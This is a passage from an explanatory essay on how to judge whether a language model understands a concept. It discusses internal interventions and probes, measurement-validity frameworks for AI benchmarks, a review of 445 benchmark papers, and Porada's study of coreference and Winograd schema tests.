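The finding is less informative about whether the model understands addition. People also memorise sums of single digits, and the model's method works for numbers it has not seen together, which would be enough to meet Millière and Rathkopf's standard.

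Some evidence also suggests that the model uses one mechanism in very different settings. A longer account in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes research on the insides of its models, describes a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. It was active in ordinary sums, tables of astronomical measurements and a list of costs. In one case, the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It predicted the year 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected.

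This result is the internal counterpart of a transfer test. It shows that the model added when nothing in the text mentioned addition, and that it used some of the same internal components as for 36 + 59. A correct year alone would not have shown this, because the model might have memorized the reference.

According to Anthropic, the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, and a person needs several hours to understand the results for a few dozen words. Some interventions also failed. The researchers thought that features for unfamiliar names helped to make the model decline questions about unknown people, but activating those features was not enough to make it decline a question about Michael Jordan. The successful swaps are good evidence about the steps the researchers changed, but they don't fully explain how the model adds.

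### When any algorithm fits

Swapping requires the evaluator to find the part of the state that holds each step. Researchers usually do this by training a map that rearranges the numbers in the state, so that each step of the proposed algorithm gets its own set of numbers. This can make the test worthless if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm that solves it.

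The reason is much the same as for probes. If a state preserves the whole input, a powerful enough map can recover the input, carry out the algorithm's steps itself, and produce a state that leads the network to the required answer. The swaps then give the predicted results even if the network never performed those steps.

Sutter and colleagues also tried this in practice. In their language task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name Juana. They tested whether models follow an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. With a complicated map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear map came close to a perfect match only for the trained model, and its accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance.

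Some swaps can still be meaningful despite these results, because the proof guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In another of their tasks, even the complicated map scored only about 50% for one algorithm, probably because the map wasn't powerful enough. But an evaluator who reports a high score should also report what the same kind of map achieves on an untrained network and with a wrong algorithm, because only the gap between the high score and these two counts as evidence. For strict dominance, the wrong algorithm could be one that looks for the largest payoff.

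Unsupervised methods for finding features also need a baseline from an untrained network. Someone who reads through thousands of features will find a few that seem to represent a familiar idea, and needs to know how often that happens when the network has learned nothing.

Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem, but it assumes that models store information along straight directions. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption. Specht and colleagues treated concepts as clusters of states that can have curved shapes, and looked for such clusters in nine model versions from four families. Typically only about 45% of the words and word parts in their sample fell into any cluster, with more in early layers than in later ones. They used the clusters to compare layers and models, so their work doesn't show whether a model relies on the clusters.

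If some concepts do have this form, a linear method could miss them. But a linear probe can also fail because it targets the wrong concept. The Othello board seemed to need a non-linear probe until someone looked for the right concept. An evaluator whose linear probe fails should therefore try related concepts before using a more powerful probe.

### What internal evidence adds to behavioural evidence

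Internal evidence is most useful when two explanations predict the same answers. If a model judges every game correctly, testing it on more games of the same kind can't show whether it compares payoffs separately for each of Ben's choices. Swaps like the one between games A and B can help settle this if they pass the checks on untrained networks and wrong algorithms. Interventions are also directly relevant to the causal account of validity and, unlike correlations across a leaderboard, provide evidence about a particular model.

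Probing and erasure can't replace behavioural tests, because a model's internal states don't come labelled with what they represent. The evaluator assigns the labels by choosing examples, and a poor choice leads to the same errors as in a behavioural test. If no game in the training set has tied payoffs, a probe for strict dominance and a probe for weak dominance will learn from identical labels. The evaluator might then find a direction, erase it, see the model fail, and still misidentify what the model lost.

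The evaluator also needs behavioural evidence to find out how widely a mechanism applies. A state that tracks strict dominance in café tables may play no part when the model advises the gardener. If the model answers the gardener correctly anyway, it may have a second mechanism, as the Othello network seemed to have for late positions. If it answers wrongly, the state found in the café games is weak evidence that the model understands strict dominance. The evaluator should therefore run probes and swaps on the gardener's tomato story as well, using directions found only from the café games.

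Failing to find a state is weaker evidence than finding one, because the information may be in another layer, spread over several words, or in a form the method can't detect. Outsiders often can't look inside a model at all, because the companies with the strongest models usually let people see only the text a model produces. Independent evaluators of those models have to rely on behaviour or on what the company reports.

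## Published standards and how existing studies measure up

Several groups of researchers have published standards for AI evaluation. These can help outsiders who have to rely on a company's reports about its model judge whether the evidence supports the claims. The standards cover evaluations in general, so anyone judging a claim about a single concept has to adapt them.

### Separating the concept, the definition and the test

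*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought ideas about measurement from the social sciences into debates about unfair algorithms. It distinguishes a construct from its operationalization, which is the procedure that turns it into numbers. One example is software that selects patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find those with the greatest needs, but the software predicted the cost of care instead. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access, so the software underestimated their needs.

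Jacobs and Wallach list seven kinds of evidence for a measure's validity. Its scores should look plausible, cover the construct, agree with other measures of it and differ from measures of other things. The scores should also predict related outcomes and support what researchers already know about the construct, and using them should have acceptable consequences. They warn that agreement with a measure nobody has validated can give false confidence. For example, two tools that both count arrests as crimes will agree and miss the same crimes. Two tests of strict dominance that both leave out ties would agree for the same kind of reason.

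*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to generative AI and separated four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by, say, understanding strict dominance. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, which could be the six uses from defining to applying, with a rule for combining them into a score. The instruments are the games, prompts and marking program, and the measurements are the resulting scores.

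Separating the levels shows whether a disagreement is about the definition or an instrument. Someone who says the gardener's tomatoes don't test strict dominance, because the weather is not a player, is disputing the definition, while someone who finds that the program rejects correct answers in an unexpected format is disputing an instrument. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers often go straight from a vague concept to an instrument. Their example is two mathematics benchmarks, one aimed at "problem-solving abilities" and the other at AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. Researchers use both to measure mathematical reasoning, so the two could rank models differently even if both are well made.

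### Matching the evidence to the claim

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start from the claim. They ask whether it is about a construct or about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, and whether the evaluator measured what the claim is about or something else. Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

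If a company claims only that its model can answer questions like these, the evaluator mainly has to check that the questions cover the three subjects and that the result holds in other settings. If the company claims that the model can answer scientific questions in general, the evaluator should also show that GPQA scores predict results on other science tests, such as real graduate exams. A claim that the model has general reasoning ability also requires evidence that GPQA measures that construct. Salaudeen and colleagues found that the paper introducing GPQA reported no correlations with other reasoning tests, and they couldn't tell whether the questions measured reasoning or specialised knowledge. Desai and colleagues later had the same trouble separating reasoning benchmarks from knowledge benchmarks.

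Wallach and colleagues' procedure starts with the concept and ends with the test. Salaudeen and colleagues also allow an evaluator to start with an existing test and work out which claims it can support. The second approach is useful for reading published studies, but an evaluator who chooses a claim after seeing the scores should test that claim on new questions.

Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, proposes a "dual-validity" framework for psychological research on language models. It combines psychologists' standards for measurement with standards for deciding whether an experiment shows cause and effect. More ambitious claims require more evidence. Using a model to sort texts may require only accuracy and consistency. Describing the model's own behaviour in psychological terms requires evidence about the construct. Claims that the model simulates people, or that its workings explain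 human thought, require still more.

Lin puts reliability first. In one example, models seemed to have human-like moral preferences, but many of these reversed when researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), recommends three checks: repeating the same test, rewording it without changing its meaning, and comparing answers to different questions about the same construct.

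The causal half of the framework applies to altered tasks. If an evaluator turns the café owners' profits into costs and the new prompt is also twice as long, a drop in accuracy could come from the added length. Lin also warns against treating 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, as some of the questionnaire studies in effect did.

### A checklist and a comparison

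In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues give eight recommendations for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define what the benchmark measures.
2. Measure only that.
3. Choose representative questions.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data.
5. Prepare for models having seen the questions.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity.

Each recommendation comes with specific tasks for the evaluator. To measure only the intended ability, for instance, the evaluator should separately test auxiliary demands such as following a format.

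Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its developers attributed the difficulty of the problems to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so Bean and colleagues suggest measuring how much each contributes. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for measuring school mathematics, but that people who use it to measure logical reasoning should explain how the two are connected.

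| Standard | What it mainly asks for | How much evidence is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and Wallach | Keep the construct separate from the way of measuring it | Validity is always a matter of degree |
| Wallach and colleagues | Write an explicit definition before building the test | No definitive answer, but more for high-stakes uses |
| Salaudeen and colleagues | Match the kind of evidence to the claim | More when the claim goes further beyond the measurement or could do more harm |
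| *Measuring what Matters* | Work through a checklist | No pass mark, but explain any item left out |
| Lin | Show reliability, then validity, and control experiments | More for more ambitious claims |

Under all five standards, evaluators should be clear about what they are measuring, and a high score alone is not enough to support a claim about a construct. The standards differ on whether a construct is always necessary. Salaudeen and colleagues accept a test that reliably predicts something useful even if nobody can say what the test measures. Lin considers construct validity central whenever a study is about the model itself. This difference doesn't matter for the claim that a model understands strict dominance, because understanding is a construct on both views.

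None of the standards specifies which predictions follow from understanding a particular concept, or which neighbouring concepts a test should rule out. For strict dominance, the evaluator has to get these from game theory. Wallach and colleagues' approach comes closest to requiring evaluators to specify them, since an explicit definition of understanding strict dominance has to state whether confusing it with weak dominance counts as failure.

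Lin gives the most attention to how a model produces its answers, and treats a process different from people's as a threat to validity. This worry is reasonable for an anxiety questionnaire, since anxiety in people involves responding to threats. It is less convincing for strict dominance because, as Millière and Rathkopf argue about addition, a method no person uses can still be a good one.

### What 445 benchmark papers reported

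Bean and colleagues based their recommendations on a systematic review of papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of 46,114 papers, 2,189 had titles or abstracts that mentioned "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model". Screening with GPT-4o mini reduced these to 522. A team of 29 experts then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and reported how language models performed on it.

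One expert answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. A second expert turned the answers into categories, which the first checked. The table gives some of the results.

| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Presented evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
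| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the task with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

The first two figures are less favorable than they look. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the papers ($0.782 \times 0.522$) gave a definition that is widely agreed on. The reviewers also counted a paper as giving evidence of validity if it merely suggested that its design better captured what users want, so the share of papers that tested validity with data must be lower.

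About 39% of the benchmarks took at least some of their questions from convenient sources. The reviewers give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

Two experts separately reviewed 46 of the papers, with an average kappa (agreement beyond chance) of .524. On a question with three possible answers, that means about 68% agreement, so the percentages in the table are rough. GPT-4o mini may also have discarded papers that belonged in the review. The review excludes benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences, and everything after 2024.

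About half of the reviewed papers stated no reason to think that their benchmark measured what its name suggested, and most gave readers no way to tell whether a difference between two models was due to chance. The review covers only what papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of validity.

### Pronouns and the Winograd schemas

*The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) examines coreference tests in much more detail. Two expressions corefer if they refer to the same thing, as "Robert" and "he" do in "Robert woke up before he went to school". Researchers have used coreference to test language understanding since the 1960s, because a reader who doesn't know who "he" is has not understood the sentence.

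In 1972, Terry Winograd described SHRDLU, a program that moved blocks in a virtual world and had to work out which block a pronoun referred to. In 1978, Hobbs showed that simple rules, such as preferring a nearby noun, resolve many pronouns, but that others require knowledge of the world. Levesque and colleagues built the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2012 from pronouns that require such knowledge. In one of its 273 problems, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase "because it was too small", so "it" must be the suitcase. In the paired problem, the last word is "large", and "it" is the trophy. The grammar is the same in both, so grammar alone can't give the answer. By 2023, language models did so well on the challenge that some of its creators declared it solved.

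Other researchers tested coreference by having people mark it in ordinary text, but their definitions differed. An early project, ACE, marked only people, organisations and places. OntoNotes, for years the standard collection, covers nearly all noun phrases and even some verbs, but it usually doesn't link two general terms, such as "trees" in a sentence about permafrost destroying trees and "trees" in the next sentence. PreCo, a collection of English exam texts, does link them. A model trained on OntoNotes failed to make this link, which is an error under PreCo's definition but not under OntoNotes's. A low score on PreCo could therefore mean that a model is bad at coreference or that it is following a different definition.

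The scoring rules differ too. Suppose a story mentions Robert five times and Samuel five times, and a model treats all ten mentions as one person. One common measure, MUC, counts links between mentions. The model joined the ten mentions with nine links, eight of them correct, so its precision is 89%. Another measure, B-cubed, calculates the share of each mention's group that refers to the same person, which gives a precision of 50%. The usual headline score averages results from these two measures and a third.

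Researchers considered Winograd schemas harder than most pronouns, so it seemed reasonable to expect that a system which did better on schemas would also do better on ordinary text. Let $U(\theta, C)$ be the performance of system $\theta$ on the schemas, $\phi$ another system and $D$ a set of pronouns from ordinary text. The expectation is that

$$U(\theta, C) > U(\phi, C) \;\Rightarrow\; U(\theta, D) > U(\phi, D)$$

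Porada tested this on five sets of schema-like problems and six sets of pronouns from ordinary text. Every question offered two candidates for the pronoun, to make the sets comparable. The test compared Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from 2024 that was given 32 worked examples, with Maverick, a specialised system trained on OntoNotes. The table shows their accuracy on three of the sets.

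| | OntoGUM (ordinary text) | PreCo (ordinary text) | Winograd schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maverick** | 90% | 94% | 71% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 84% | 88% | 82% |

The ranking reversed, so the expectation was wrong. The other sets showed the same pattern, except that Maverick did better on one schema-like set, which researchers made by altering real forum posts. OntoGUM follows the same definition as OntoNotes, which may have helped Maverick on OntoGUM, but Maverick also did better on PreCo, which doesn't follow that definition.

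Llama may have been trained on some of the schemas, since one estimate is that up to 30% of them appear in the training text of such models. But it also did better on problems from Winogrande, a larger schema-like set with almost no known leakage. Porada suggests that schemas suit language models because a model can replace the pronoun with each candidate and compare how likely the resulting sentences are, which is close to what it was trained to do. This hypothesis is untested. Porada did test whether Llama was overlooking grammatical clues, but telling it each candidate's gender raised its accuracy on one set of ordinary text only from 86% to 87%.

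The two kinds of test seem to measure partly different abilities. A combined system that used Maverick for things a text mentions often and Llama for the rest did at least as well as the better of the two on all three sets in the table. Newer models may do well on both kinds of test, but good results on schemas alone would not show that.

Porada also re-examined progress on OntoNotes. Over about five years, researchers had published new methods with steadily higher scores, but they often built their systems on different language models. When Porada compared five systems while controlling for the underlying model, most of the reported improvement disappeared. The newer systems did score higher, but researchers had credited the new methods with gains that came mostly from stronger base models. Controls of the kind Lin recommends would have caught this mistake.

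Researchers can avoid relying on a disputed definition of coreference by testing something narrower. Resolving some pronouns requires judging which of two events is more plausible, so Porada tested that judgement alone. Language models from around 2021 could rate a person breathing as very plausible and a dentist breathing as implausible. Since dentists are people, these ratings are inconsistent however coreference is defined.

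### Cost, speed and usefulness

Wallach and colleagues accept the objection that getting AI researchers to adopt their framework would take a lot of work, but they say any other way of fixing current evaluations would too.

Some of the costs are modest. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors to run 53 models on 56 benchmarks. At $3 an hour, that would be roughly $3,000, not counting staff time or fees for closed models. They published the results, so someone with a new benchmark can run it on a few of the same models and check which existing benchmarks it resembles.

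In the bias test DecodingTrust-Fair, a model guesses from details such as race, gender and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. On average, the test correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in average absolute correlation was .14 (95% confidence interval from .05 to .24), so the test may partly measure what models know about real inequality.

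An evaluator studying a single concept can write down a definition and report a confidence interval at almost no cost. Recruiting people who know game theory costs more, but an evaluator who can't afford it can still make the narrower claim that the model answers a certain kind of question correctly.

A harder objection to answer is that models change faster than anyone can validate tests for them. Lin says evidence of reliability expires with each new version, and companies sometimes update a model without announcing it. A careful study of a model may therefore appear after most people have stopped using it.

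Much of the work can still be reused when a new model comes out. The definition of strict dominance, the program that checks the games and the results from human participants stay the same, and an evaluator can rerun an automated test within hours. But the reasoning that connects success with understanding may no longer hold. In 2012, it was sensible to think that a program would need knowledge of the world to solve Winograd schemas. If Porada's hypothesis is right, language models can solve many of them another way. Evaluators should therefore check for new shortcuts when a new kind of model appears, though perhaps not at every release, since Desai and colleagues' main results were similar for older and newer models.

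Others object that a useful prediction is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a test of Mathematical Olympiad problems. If it reliably predicts how well models answer linear algebra textbook questions, people can use it for that purpose without settling what mathematical reasoning is. Jacobs and Wallach likewise treat prediction mainly as evidence of a measure's usefulness, not its meaning.

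This is right, but the prediction has to be about what people care about. Even a perfect prediction of costs would not have found the patients with the greatest needs. The prediction also has to be checked. Someone who chose Llama over Maverick for ordinary text because of Llama's score on Winograd schemas would have picked the less accurate system.

When people can test a model on the job they want it to do, they may not need to claim that it understands anything. A publisher that wants to know who each "he" refers to in its novels can try two systems on a few hundred pronouns from those novels and use the better one. A school looking for an economics tutor is more likely to need such a claim, because it can't list in advance everything its students will ask.
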